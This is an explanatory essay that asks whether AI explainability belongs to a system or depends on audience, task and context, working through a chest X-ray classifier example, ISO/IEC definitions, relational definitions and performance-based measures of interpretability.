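# Is explainability a property of an AI system, or does it depend on the task, the machine and the people using it?

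## What does it mean to call an AI system explainable?

In ordinary use, an AI system is explainable when someone can find out why it gave a particular output, or how it works in general. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) traces this goal back to early expert systems such as MYCIN, which encoded the logic of a specialist's decisions. The first explanations were raw traces of the program's steps, and understanding them required the technical knowledge of the program's designer. The field is now called explainable AI, or XAI, and deals mostly with machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to many examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so nobody can simply look the rules up.

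People commonly talk about explainability as something a system has, like size or speed. If they are right, a manufacturer can test for it once and label the system accordingly. Others object that the claim that a system is explainable is incomplete unless it specifies to whom, in which respect and in what situation. On this view, a manufacturer's test cannot settle whether a system is explainable, because the people who will eventually read its explanations are not part of the test. Hospitals that buy such systems and legislators who require explanations by law adopt one of these views, even if they do not notice.

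### A doctor, an X-ray and a heatmap

A doctor might read chest X-rays with the help of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. For each X-ray, the classifier outputs a score for pneumonia, and the doctor sees a heatmap next to the X-ray, a copy of the image with some regions in red. Trenta (2022) shows a similar pair of images in *ISO/IEC 25000 and AI Product Quality Measurement Perspectives* and describes the red region as the area of the chest that mainly led the system to its diagnosis.

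The hospital's classifier is very likely a deep neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of numerical parameters set by training. Engineers call such a system a black box. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish two situations that the term covers. The owner may keep the workings secret, or the workings may be too complex for any human to follow even with full access. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC name these situations separately in their joint specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025). They use "closed box" where outsiders can obtain only the outputs, and "opaque box" where the model does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form. The classifier may well be both, in which case it would remain opaque even if the vendor published every parameter and it was no longer closed.

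The heatmap is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One way to make it, which Trenta describes, is to hide parts of the image one at a time. Suppose the classifier gives the film a pneumonia score of 0.90. The software covers one small square and runs the classifier again. If the score drops to 0.35, that square gets a weight of 0.55; if it drops to 0.89, the square gets 0.01. Once every square has a weight, the software colours the heaviest ones red. Grad-CAM, the method behind Trenta's picture, instead calculates its weights from signals inside the network. For inputs that come as a table, such as the accounts of a company that wants a loan, a usual choice is the Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when a feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Each method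 produces a list of places or items with weights. A red patch over the lower left lung shows that something there affected the score, but the doctor has to guess what it was, perhaps a shadow, an edge or a flaw in the film.

Other kinds of explanation answer other questions. An example-based explanation would show the doctor the earlier X-rays that the classifier treats as most similar to the new one, together with their diagnoses. A counterfactual explanation answers a "what if" question. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes it as showing the user what conditions would have led to a different result. For example, the doctor might learn that the score would have fallen below the threshold for pneumonia if a particular cloudy area had been clear. Someone refused a bank loan can act on such an explanation by paying off a debt, whereas a doctor cannot change a lung in the same way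 but can check whether the cloudy area is really there.

Heatmaps, similar cases and counterfactuals are usually post hoc explanations, computed after training from a model that nobody can read. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree that could lead a doctor to a diagnosis through yes-or-no branches based on five or six measurements. Rosenfeld and Richardson count small trees as transparent and deep networks as unintelligible without a separate tool. The tree's explanation is the computation itself, whereas a post hoc explanation is separate and can differ from what the model computed. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes that computation. Simulatability is a person's ability to work out the model's output for herself, which *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) likens to being able to "think along" with the system.

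An explanation can also be sensible and true without giving the actual basis for the decision. Suppose the software adds a sentence to the film, "dense shadow in the lower left lobe, typical of pneumonia". The shadow may be there and may be a good reason for the diagnosis, even if the classifier reacted to something else. ISO/IEC call this a justification, meaning information that is enough to support the decision but implies nothing about what produced it. A rationale, in their terms, is what the decision was actually based on. They allow an explanation to express either, but a doctor who wants to know whether to rely on the classifier for the next film needs the rationale.

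### Three words with no fixed borders

Authors use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" with overlapping meanings. Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms, including "intelligibility" and "sensemaking", that writers in the field often use interchangeably without defining them.

Authors who do define explainability and interpretability contradict each other. Rosenfeld and Richardson use explainability only for the understanding that the user actually reaches, and apply interpretability and transparency to representations of the machine's logic. They call a representation transparent only if the user can readily understand it and it matches the real logic. An introduction to the subject published by Orange, the French telecommunications company, nearly reverses these definitions. It treats explainability as a property of the system, and interpretability as the aim that a target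 audience should understand the system's behaviour, with or without explainability methods. ISO/IEC chose not to distinguish the two words in the 2025 specification.

The term "transparency" is used a little more consistently. ISO/IEC use it to mean communicating appropriate information about a system to its stakeholders, and *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* likewise ties it mainly to disclosing technical properties. A hospital's classifier can therefore be transparent, with its data sources, known limits and error rates documented, even if a doctor has no idea why it gave a particular X-ray a score of 0.90. A workable division, which fits much but not all of this usage, uses "transparency" for disclosure, "interpretability" for models whose workings a person can follow directly, and "explainability" for the broader aim that post hoc tools also serve.

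Many authors write about explainability without defining it. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviews 105 studies from one subfield, and only 56 of them define it, even implicitly.

### Explainability as a property of the machine

The property view holds that explainability is a feature of the machine, regardless of who uses it or why. The most official statement of this view is in the 2022 vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989. Its definition, as reproduced by the trade association ITI (2022), calls explainability a "property of an AI system", meaning that the system can express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. ITI adds that the aim is to answer why the system made its decision, not to argue that the decision was the best one. A classifier that misreads an X-ray can therefore still be explainable, if the doctor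 can learn what caused the error.

The same standard also treats explainability as a property of the AI system, which it defines as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or recommendations for objectives set by humans (ISO/IEC, 2022). This definition does not include the doctor. The standard lists explainability under trustworthiness, alongside robustness and reliability, and its introduction presents shared concepts as a way to help people compare products and select one. This is a reasonable motive for treating explainability as a property, since a hospital choosing among three classifiers would want to compare them on it.

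Trenta proposes an overall quality score for an AI product, Q = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ / Bᵢⱼ), where i runs over characteristics such as accuracy and explainability, Wᵢ is the weight of each characteristic, Mᵢⱼ is the product's result on the j-th measure of it, and Bᵢⱼ is the best result that any comparable product has reached. Each Mᵢⱼ depends only on the implementation, meaning the type of model, the algorithm with its code and parameters, and the training, so no variable represents the person reading an explanation. The weights do depend on the kind of software. Trenta thinks explainability or transparency should count most in evaluating a program for automated X-ray diagnosis, and reliability in evaluating one that only processes the images. But the weight changes only how much explainability counts towards the total, not how it is measured. Oddly, in his loan example, Trenta would record the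 list of Shapley values under explainability, although that list is itself an explanation rather than a score for one.

Explainability could be a property of an AI system even though the 2022 definition mentions humans. Solubility in water is a property of salt, although its definition mentions water. The comparison would hold if people were as uniform as water, but readers of heatmaps vary much more. ISO and IEC seem to have recognized this difficulty. Their 2025 definition still calls explainability a "property of an AI system" but ties it to "a given human audience". The accompanying text adds that the right way to achieve explainability depends on the context and on the people with a stake in the system. The definition therefore still treats explainability as a property, but one that is not fully specified until a particular audience is named.

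### Explainable to whom, in what respect and where

In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) argue that a system is explainable only with respect to some aspect of it and some target group. Their example is a car's navigation system that directs the driver off the motorway and straight back on again because there has been an accident on the skipped stretch. The system received the accident report as a coded traffic message. The message log would be enough explanation for an engineer, but an average driver couldn't understand it. A small accident symbol on the map might be all she needs.

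*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) defines explainability for requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do before anyone builds it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) presents that definition alongside later ones. Under the 2019 definition, a system is explainable if some means can produce, in a given context, an explanation of a certain aspect of the matter in question for a target group. Something is an explanation only if working through it in that context makes any representative member of the group understand. The word "representative" allows a system to count as explainable to drivers in general even if one driver who cannot read maps does not understand the explanation.

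Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers, discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists, and arrived at a similar definition. They call a system S explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A and in a context C, exactly when there is an explainer E who can give A a body of information I that enables A to understand X in C. Each of these variables has a natural value in the doctor example.

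| Slot | What it stands for | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| S | the system | the chest X-ray classifier |
| X | the aspect to understand | which part of this film raised the pneumonia score |
| A | the addressee | a doctor who reads chest films every day |
| C | the context | routine reading, a few minutes per film |
| E | the explainer | the heatmap software |
| I | the information | the heatmap for this film |

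If the heatmap is faithful and the doctor knows from looking at it which region drove the score, then the classifier is explainable to her in this respect and in this setting.

If the aspect to be explained changes, the answer can change too. The doctor may now want to know why the pattern in the red region counted towards pneumonia rather than heart failure, which can also cloud a lung. The heatmap doesn't show this, and unless another explainer can, the classifier is not explainable in this respect, even though the machine and the doctor are the same as before. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whose theory Rosenfeld and Richardson summarise, held that every explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that", so a new alternative makes a new question.

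Explainability also depends on the addressee, even when the aspect being explained stays the same. A patient who looks at the heatmap in place of his doctor sees a red stain over some grey ribs. He cannot tell what he is looking at, so he does not learn which part of his lung raised the score. If the heatmap software is the only explainer, the classifier is not explainable to him. If the doctor talks him through the picture, she becomes the explainer, and the classifier may be explainable to him. A developer looking for a fault is a different addressee. ISO/IEC expect developers to need explanations in terms of the system's inner characteristics, which users may not understand.

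A change of context alone can change whether a system is explainable. In an emergency room, the same doctor may have ten seconds to look at the film and no time to compare the red region with the anatomy beneath it. Bohlender and Köhl allow that a complicated matter may be explainable in one context but not in another where time is short.

If the hospital switches the heatmap software off, the classifier stops being explainable to the doctor unless someone else can explain it, such as a vendor engineer who can run the analysis on request. The explainer need not be a machine, and Bohlender and Köhl accept a printed manual as an explanation of what a system can do. If the software shows the doctor the network's internal signals as columns of numbers, she has the data behind the heatmap but, like the driver with the message log, cannot understand it. If the hospital replaces the network with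 the small decision tree, she can follow the branches herself and needs no separate software. She could not follow a tree with thousands of branches, so even whether a model is "simple enough to read" depends on the reader.

Anyone asking whether a system is explainable has to fix the slots S, X, A and C. The system then counts as explainable if there is some explainer and some information that would suffice. So one bad heatmap does not prove a classifier unexplainable, since a better one may be available. How permissive the definition is depends on how broadly one reads "there is". If a patient expert with unlimited time always counts as available, almost any system becomes explainable to almost anyone. Bohlender and Köhl rule this out by requiring a means that can actually produce the explanation, so existence in theory is not enough.

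This is the relational view, on which a machine is explainable only to certain people, for a certain task, in a certain setting. Once these are specified, whether the doctor understands is a question of fact, just as whether one person is taller than another depends on both of them but can be settled by measuring. Bohlender and Köhl insist that it is not enough for her to feel that she understands. They also leave room for the ordinary use of "explainable" on its own. They expect each field to settle, in time, what has to be explainable to whom, and the word can then refer to that standard.

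Philosophers have mostly held that explaining depends on people and their purposes. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) sorts the theories of explanation that followed Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 model into five families, and classes all of them except causal realism as pragmatic in this sense.

The main weakness of the definitions is that they depend largely on the word "understand". Bohlender and Köhl admit that it is vague and leave it to psychologists and specialists in each field to make it precise. The schema also treats the task as part of the context instead of listing it separately. Leue and colleagues therefore add an explicit goal, and they also want the information to be provably correct and to contribute measurably to understanding. Their examples are a coffee machine and a traffic control system. Engineers can derive explanations for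 systems like these from a correct model. A classifier that learned from films has no such model, so a demand for proof would probably rule out most of its heatmaps.

### Understanding and results

The performance view measures explainability by how well people and machine together complete the task. In the X-ray case, this team performance might be the share of films that end with the right diagnosis. It depends on the doctor and the films as well as on the classifier, so anyone who holds the performance view also holds the relational view. But someone can hold the relational view without the performance view, by saying that the heatmap explains the output to the doctor but not to the patient while denying that the number of correct diagnoses measures explainability.

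Understanding and team performance can each improve without the other. If the doctor makes no mistakes during a week of easy films, a good explanation may teach her a great deal about the classifier, but it cannot raise her score. If the vendor, without telling her, hides the classifier's output on a type of film where it often errs, the score goes up even though she understands no more than before. Bohlender and Köhl similarly warn that an engineer who receives a ready-made fix can repair a software fault without understanding it.

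People also want things from explanations that a diagnosis score doesn't measure. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than a hundred publications and listed 29 such wants. They assigned them to five groups: users, developers, deployers, regulators and the people affected by a system's decisions. A patient may want to know whether the system treated him fairly, and a regulator may want to know who is accountable for its errors. Better joint performance of human and machine is one of the 29. In their model, an explanation first has to produce understanding, which then helps to satisfy the want in question. This is also a way to judge explanations by their results, but it counts many results instead of one. They found that most of the publications they reviewed claimed such benefits without testing them.

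A defender of the performance view can fairly reply that a diagnosis is easy to score, while understanding is hard to observe. Bohlender and Köhl suggest testing for understanding through its effects, such as whether the engineer can now find the fault, though they caution against trusting such a test too far. They treat these effects as sometimes misleading evidence of something in the engineer's head. On the performance view, explainability consists in the effects themselves, and that claim needs a separate argument.

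## Why judge the human and the machine together?

The argument for the performance view runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation is for someone, who wants it for some purpose.
2. People use the machine inside a larger system, in which a person makes the decision.
3. What matters is how well that larger system does its task.
4. Therefore, people should judge explanations by what they add to the larger system's performance.

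In the hospital, the heatmap is there to help the doctor, who signs the diagnosis, and the patient needs that diagnosis to be right. So the hospital should count how many more films the doctor diagnoses correctly when she sees the classifier's score and the heatmap than when she sees the score alone. Suppose she gets 80 films out of 100 right on her own, 88 with the score, and 89 with the score and the heatmap. The heatmap has added one correct diagnosis. Comparing 89 with 80 would also credit it with the eight that came from the score.

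Philosophers, human factors researchers and software designers arrived at these premises separately, and many of them stopped short of the conclusion.

### An explanation is for someone

The best-known philosophical case for the opening premise comes from van Fraassen (1980), who held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. He compared the word "explanation" with "son". Every son is a man, but calling someone a son relates him to his parents, just as calling a statement an explanation relates it to a question. AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation* lists three things that fix the question in his theory: the topic, which is the fact someone wants explained; the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives to that fact; and the relevance relation, which determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer. A doctor and a developer could therefore ask different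 questions in the same words. Both could ask why the classifier gave a film 0.90 rather than 0.30, but the doctor wants an answer about the lung, while the developer wants one about the training data.

Van Fraassen treated explanation as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, whereas earlier philosophers had included only the theory and the fact. The context helps to determine which answer is correct, but correctness doesn't depend on whether the person who asked goes on to make better decisions. His theory therefore supports only the relational view.

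The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected to van Fraassen's theory of explanation because, without limits on what counts as relevant, it would let almost anything explain almost anything. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, likewise complains that the theory lacks any objectivity. One attraction of measuring performance is that it is more objective, since the person who asks for an explanation doesn't decide how many diagnoses are correct.

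Explainability can also be objective when it is defined relative to an audience and a purpose. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) treat explaining as communication that aims at understanding, and understanding as the ability to draw the right inferences. On this view, someone who has read a whole textbook about computers but cannot work out that his own machine stopped because the hard disk broke does not understand computers. They define a phenomenon as explainable by an explainer to an audience to the extent that the explainer can convey information that enables the audience to draw the inferences about it that they need for the purposes of the conversation. Once the speakers have named an audience and a purpose, whether the audience can draw those inferences is a matter of fact.

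The relevant purposes are those of whoever is discussing the system, and the audience may not share them. A regulator who cares about the right to contest a diagnosis can therefore correctly say that a classifier is not explainable to patients, even if no patient has asked for an explanation.

Nyrup and Robinson accept an awkward consequence of their definition. If an AI system predicts that a patient will not come out of a coma, and the relatives believe in astrology and want only a coherent story about the illness, then an account of the position of the stars would be a good explanation. They reply that people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and that giving relatives only a coherent one would arguably be paternalistic. They think this ethical objection is stronger than a dispute about what counts as explanatory. They still judge an explanation by what it enables its audience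 to infer, so a doctor who can draw every inference she needs has received a good explanation, even if she then misdiagnoses the patient because she is tired. This is a relational view, but it is close to the performance view because people's inferences can be tested.

A later revision of the framework, by Nyrup and new co-authors, puts more emphasis on the people involved. In the abstract, which appears in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026), they describe explanation as interaction instead of a transfer of information. They argue that an explanation's quality depends on both technical properties, such as faithfulness, and how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts.

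The means-end account of explainable AI, which comes from epistemology, leads to a similar position. On this account, an explanation method is a tool, and whether it is the right one depends on what needs explaining, to whom, and for what goal. For example, a counterfactual may tell a refused loan applicant that she would have received the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. This is a good way to show her how the program treated her application, but it may not help her get the loan next time, because it describes the program and leaves out cause and effect in the world. If she changes jobs to earn more, her short time with the new employer may count against her. The means-end account therefore also judges explanations by their results, but the goal determines which results matter, and correct joint decisions are only one goal among many.

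Páez argues for the premise differently. He argues that scientific explanations have to be true, and that nobody has the kind of access to a deep neural network that a true explanation of one of its outputs would require. He therefore proposes aiming for understanding, which tolerates some falsehood. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but passengers can use it as long as it has the right lines, stations and intersections. A simple model that approximates a black box can work in the same way. How much distortion is acceptable depends partly on the users' expertise and how much time they have. It also depends on the machine, because the simple model has to approximate it closely enough, and users need to know where the approximation fails. Páez wants the understanding to be objective, so a map that left out a line would be inadequate even if passengers liked it.

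Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) take the premise furthest in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. They describe explanation as an interaction among the material offered, the learner's knowledge, beliefs and goals, and the immediate demands of the situation, rather than a property of texts or diagrams. On their view, material that helps nobody is not yet an explanation, whatever its author intended. They go further than van Fraassen and Páez because they count a good effect as part of what makes something an explanation.

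Most of the effects that Mueller and colleagues list concern understanding. After a successful explanation, users can predict what the AI will do, including when it will go wrong, and can tell other people how it works. But the list also includes using the AI efficiently and effectively for its intended purpose. They recommend evaluating the whole "human-machine work system", not just the AI or its users, and they call human performance in actual use an arbiter of success. Of all these accounts, theirs comes closest to the performance view.

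### The doctor and the classifier as one system

The premise about the larger system comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. In 1983 Erik Hollnagel and David Woods argued that designers should stop analysing the operator and the machine separately and treat them as a single cognitive system. They later called this a joint cognitive system and defined it by what it does, such as keeping a power station under control, rather than by its parts.

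The separate accuracies of a doctor and a classifier do not determine how accurate they are together. Suppose that the doctor alone misreads 15 films out of 100, the classifier misreads 10, and they never misread the same film. They then disagree on 25 films. If the doctor keeps her diagnosis when they agree and always sides with whichever is right when they disagree, she gets all 100 films right. If she always sides with whichever is wrong, she gets 75 right, fewer than the 85 she gets alone or the classifier's 90. A heatmap could raise the joint score by helping her see which of them is wrong, but separate tests of the classifier and the unaided doctor would not detect this improvement.

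Mueller and colleagues also report ten rules for machines in such teams, based on work by Gary Klein and others on how people coordinate. For example, a machine should be predictable, and its human colleagues should be able to direct it and see its status and what it is about to do. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a machine can be a good team member only if people can observe and understand it. These are requirements on the machine's design, so engineers who think in terms of teams still have features of the machine to build and check.

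According to *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022), the explainer and the explainee each pick out certain features of a situation and have some notion of why those features are relevant. An explanation succeeds when the features they pick and their notions of relevance overlap sufficiently. In a report on the same approach, CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, sorts relevance into three levels. A "cluster" is a group of features that typically occur together, a "belief" is a reason why they do, and a "policy" connects the belief with an action.

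Baber and colleagues illustrate the model with a training exercise for intelligence analysts. Different pieces of evidence describe boxes on a yacht and in a van as "machine parts", "electricals" and shoeboxes of white powder. One analyst can point out all three descriptions to another, but this explains nothing unless the colleague also accepts that they may refer to the same cargo, and that the first two may be deliberately misleading. If she does, she has a reason to order forensic tests on the boxes. She may instead dispute which features matter, or ask what would follow if one of them were absent. Baber and colleagues think few AI systems allow this kind of challenge. Most display some features and leave the user to guess why they matter.

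Baber and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on road traffic. Participants saw a map and a chart of traffic density and flow at a motorway ramp, and chose whether to let traffic through faster, slow it down or do nothing. The computer then displayed its own answer, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change theirs before submitting it. They often treated the computer's answer as something to confirm, and commonly failed to notice when it referred to a different ramp or when the computer had misread the chart. Baber and colleagues consider this especially problematic when the computer is right more than 80 per cent of the time but not always, because users then have to check its answers in more detail than if it were usually wrong or never wrong. The participants had the map, the chart and the computer's answer in front of them, so their mistakes lay in how they compared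 these. This is good evidence for studying the human and the machine together, although the experiment does not show that a better explanation would have fixed the problem.

The premise also assumes that a person decides, and it isn't always clear who that is. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system. Creators build it, operators work with it directly, executors make decisions based on its outputs, and decision-subjects are affected by those decisions. Data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train it, and examiners audit it. In online advertising, the executor is the website that displays the winning advert, so no individual considers the output before the advert appears. In medicine, Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the executor was the doctor, who acts on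 the system's advice, or the patient, who ultimately chooses the treatment.

Their title also suggests a broader claim than their definitions support. They define explainability as the level to which a system can clarify the cause of its outputs, and interpretability as the level to which someone gains and can use the information it provides. By these definitions, "to whom?" is a question about interpretability, and explainability is still a property of the machine.

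### What counts as doing well

Usability is the best precedent for judging a product by what people achieve with it. The international standard ISO 9241-11, first published in 1998 and revised in 2018, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can use a product to achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. By this definition, a ticket machine with large buttons and short menus can be usable for a commuter with a minute to spare and unusable for a tourist who doesn't know the fare zones. The definition also makes people's results part of the measure, because effectiveness means how accurately and completely they achieve their goals.

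Explainability could develop in the same way, since its relational definitions already include an addressee and a context, much like the specified users and context of use in the usability standard. But usability has no counterpart to faithfulness. A ticket machine only has to get everyone the right ticket quickly, whereas an explanation also has to describe something accurately, and it can fail at that even when people do well with it. The usability standard also has three measures, and a product may do well on one and badly on another. A single team score doesn't account for the twenty minutes a doctor needed to reach the right diagnosis, unless the score includes time.

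The phrase "specified goals" also leaves open who specifies them. Tomsett and colleagues point out that people in different roles can have conflicting goals. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants will game a system they understand too well. An explanation that helps applicants manipulate their data makes the larger system worse if performance is measured by loans repaid, but the same explanation may make it better if performance is measured by successful challenges to unfair refusals. Neither measure is neutral, and Nyrup and Robinson would have people settle which purposes to serve through open ethical argument. People who take the performance view also need to do this before they can start measuring.

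Once a task is fixed, it helps determine which information is worth giving. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which types of decision it was designed to support. They were not interested in an explanation of what had caused the sepsis, because they would treat the patient the same way regardless. A developer who judged the tool only by how fully it explained each prediction would have overlooked what the clinicians wanted to know.

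Other purposes involve no decision that could be scored. Nyrup and Robinson's main example is a model that predicts whether patients will recover consciousness after a brain injury, from a brain scan and a few clinical details. It was right for 88 per cent of patients in a separate validation set, and it is a linear function of only nine inputs, several of which measure activity in brain areas that neuroscientists already study. Nyrup and Robinson conclude that the model is plausibly very explainable to researchers who want to compare its correlations with earlier findings about these areas. Those researchers are not making decisions about patients. An evaluator could invent a task for them and score it, but would have to choose one that matched what they wanted to understand, so the standard would still be understanding.

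### From depending on people to a measure

A property can depend on people without being measured by how well they perform. A pharmacist may be able to read a handwritten prescription that the patient cannot, or read it in daylight but not in a dim corridor, so legibility is relational. But a prescription is legible if the reader can make out the words, even if the dose is wrong. Usability differs because its definition includes the results people get. The relational view alone cannot settle whether explainability is more like legibility or usability.

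Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, was one of the first to propose a test of results. His *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) discussed intelligibility to the user as a goal for machine learning in addition to accuracy. In 1988 he proposed three criteria. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as a set of rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data.

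Michie's strong criterion fits the property view, since an engineer can check for symbolic output without users. Only a trial with people can show whether a program meets the ultra-strong criterion, and such trials have produced both successes and failures. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that machine-learned rules could leave people worse off than if they had learned alone. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations written by a language model were not enough to teach people a strategy for finding faults in circuits.

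The comparison with someone who studied only the data separates the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of practice. Michie anticipated the performance view by judging explanations by their results, but he measured the person's own performance after the lesson, not the performance of the person and machine together. If the doctor learns the classifier's rules well enough to apply them herself, her own score may rise to the classifier's level, but she will make the same mistakes as the classifier and can no longer catch its errors. Conversely, the vendor who hides the classifier's output on films that it often misreads improves the team's score without teaching her anything.

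Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a more flexible scheme in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), with three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Who takes part | An example for the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | real users doing the real task | doctors diagnose films with and without the heatmap |
| Human-grounded | people doing a simplified task | volunteers use the heatmap to predict the classifier's output |
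| Functionally grounded | nobody | a program counts the branches of the decision tree |

Application-grounded evaluation comes closest to what the performance view requires, and it is also the most expensive. Páez describes a 2011 study that would count as human-grounded. Its 51 participants, all graduate business students, solved credit-scoring problems using decision tables, decision trees or two kinds of rules. Participants were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables. He thinks the study is of limited use because the models were extremely simple and the participants so similar. A business student using a small table is in a very different situation from a doctor using a neural network, and a defender of the performance view would say that only a test on the real task can show what helps the doctor.

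Doshi-Velez and Kim, however, offered their levels as ways to gather evidence about interpretability. They defined interpretability itself as the ability to explain or present something in terms that a human can understand, not as a score on any level. They also thought the need for it arises from "an incompleteness in the problem formalization", a phrase Tomsett and colleagues quote. For example, a hospital cannot list in advance every way a classifier might be unsafe or unfair. If it could, engineers could test for each one directly and the doctor would need explanations less.

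This is a serious difficulty for the performance view, because a team score is itself a formalization of the problem. If Doshi-Velez and Kim are right, people need explanations most where the score leaves something out, and the score will not show what the explanations contribute there. The hospital can extend the score, for instance by counting errors separately for men and women, but only after somebody has noticed what it leaves out, and helping people notice that may be the purpose of the explanation.

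The four-step argument therefore needs another premise to reach its conclusion. One possible premise is that explanations serve only to help the team with its task. That is false for the neuroscientists, and for a regulator who wants to know who is accountable for an error. Another is that team performance is the best available evidence of whether an explanation works. This is more plausible when someone wants the explanation in order to make a decision, and it supports a more modest conclusion. If a hospital buys heatmap software to improve its diagnoses, and careful trials find no improvement, the software has failed at what the hospital bought it to do, however faithful the heatmaps are. The classifier may still have been explainable to the doctor.

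Páez opposes settling for "functional" understanding, which covers how a model's outputs vary with its inputs but not what goes on inside it. He says that stopping there means trusting the model like an oracle. A model that has been reliable so far may have picked up patterns that will not hold in future data, and past accuracy alone cannot reveal this. Past team performance is limited evidence for the same reason. A doctor and a classifier may have an excellent record on films from one scanner and do badly when the hospital replaces it. A doctor who understood what the classifier relied on might foresee the problem. The hospital could test the team on films from several scanners, but that would help only with the changes somebody has thought of.

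Defenders of the performance view must also account for explanations that work because they mislead. Mueller and colleagues observe that inaccurate explanations sometimes work better for some users and purposes. Suppose the vendor knows which type of film the classifier tends to misread, and has the software paint a false red patch outside the lungs on every such film. The doctor concludes that the classifier relied on the wrong part of the image, ignores its score and makes the right diagnosis. Team performance improves, so on the performance view explainability does too, even though she now has a false belief about what the classifier did. Defenders of the view can accept that result, or they can require explanations to be faithful as well, in which case team performance is no longer the only measure.

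## Can explainability be measured as a gain in performance?

Measuring explainability as a gain in performance requires deciding whose performance counts, on which task, and compared with what. Three groups of researchers have written formulas that specify these choices. All three formulas measure the value of information by how much it improves somebody's decisions, but they differ in who receives the information and what the receiver can already see.

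### A teacher and a student

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, define interpretability relative to a target model, their term for whoever or whatever receives the information. The target can be a doctor, but it can also be a small decision tree or another neural network. A procedure, such as a method for extracting rules from a complex model, passes information to the target, and an evaluator compares the target's errors before and after. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

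e(after) ≤ δ · e(before),

where e(before) is the target's expected error on the task without the information and e(after) is its expected error with it. The closer δ is to 0, the more interpretable the procedure. If a heatmap cut a doctor's errors from 20 films in 100 to 15, δ would be 0.75. Tomsett and colleagues called this, to their knowledge, the first formal, quantifiable definition of interpretability.

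The target has to remain the same kind of model. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, may receive better weights but can't become a deep network. Without this condition, a procedure could get an excellent δ by replacing the student with the teacher.

The running example is a linear model that predicts people's medical costs from 32 groups of diagnoses. Its average error was 103.64 per cent of the average cost, while a complex model with 264 diagnosis categories had an error of 96.52 per cent. Health researchers picked 19 of the detailed categories and added them to the simple model, and its error fell to 95.83 per cent, slightly below the complex model's. So δ is 95.83/103.64, or about 0.925. In another example the target is a person, an engineer at a semiconductor plant. The engineer read a list of at most four rules that a program had derived from production data, noticed a problem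 with some gas flows and fixed it. The share of wafers outside specification fell from 20 to 19 per cent, so δ is 0.95.

Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that unless interpretation is tied to performance, anything could count as an explanation of anything else. Kitcher and Salmon made the same complaint about van Fraassen's theory. In *TIP*, a longer version revised in 2018, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) add that an observer who cannot ask the target what it has understood can detect a transfer of information only through a change in performance. That is a good reason to use performance as evidence of interpretability, but not to equate the two.

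They also compare the procedure to a teacher, the target to a student, and the observer to a parent who tests the student before and after the lesson. If the student does worse afterwards, δ is above 1, and they call the teacher "interpretable but bad". This uses the word in a different sense, in which a lesson is interpretable if it affects the student at all. The definition ranks procedures for one target and one task, but it cannot separate interpretable procedures from the rest, because any procedure satisfies the inequality if δ is large enough.

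The ranking also depends heavily on what the evaluator chooses as the "before". In one study converted to this measure, 47 students used machine-learned rules to judge whether patients had a certain disease. Students who saw the rules as a decision set answered 97 per cent of the questions correctly, which gives a δ of 0.06. Those who saw a decision list answered 82 per cent correctly, which gives a δ of 0.36. But both values use a starting error of 50 per cent, which is what random guessing would produce on true-or-false questions, not a measurement of how well students could do without the rules. The comparison between the two formats is therefore more trustworthy than either δ.

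The choice of performance measure matters even more. Where a task has no explicit score, Dhurandhar and colleagues allow the user's satisfaction or confidence in the model to be used instead. A placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the machine's reasons, could then get a good δ because it reassures users. The vendor's false red patches could too, since the formula has no term for faithfulness.

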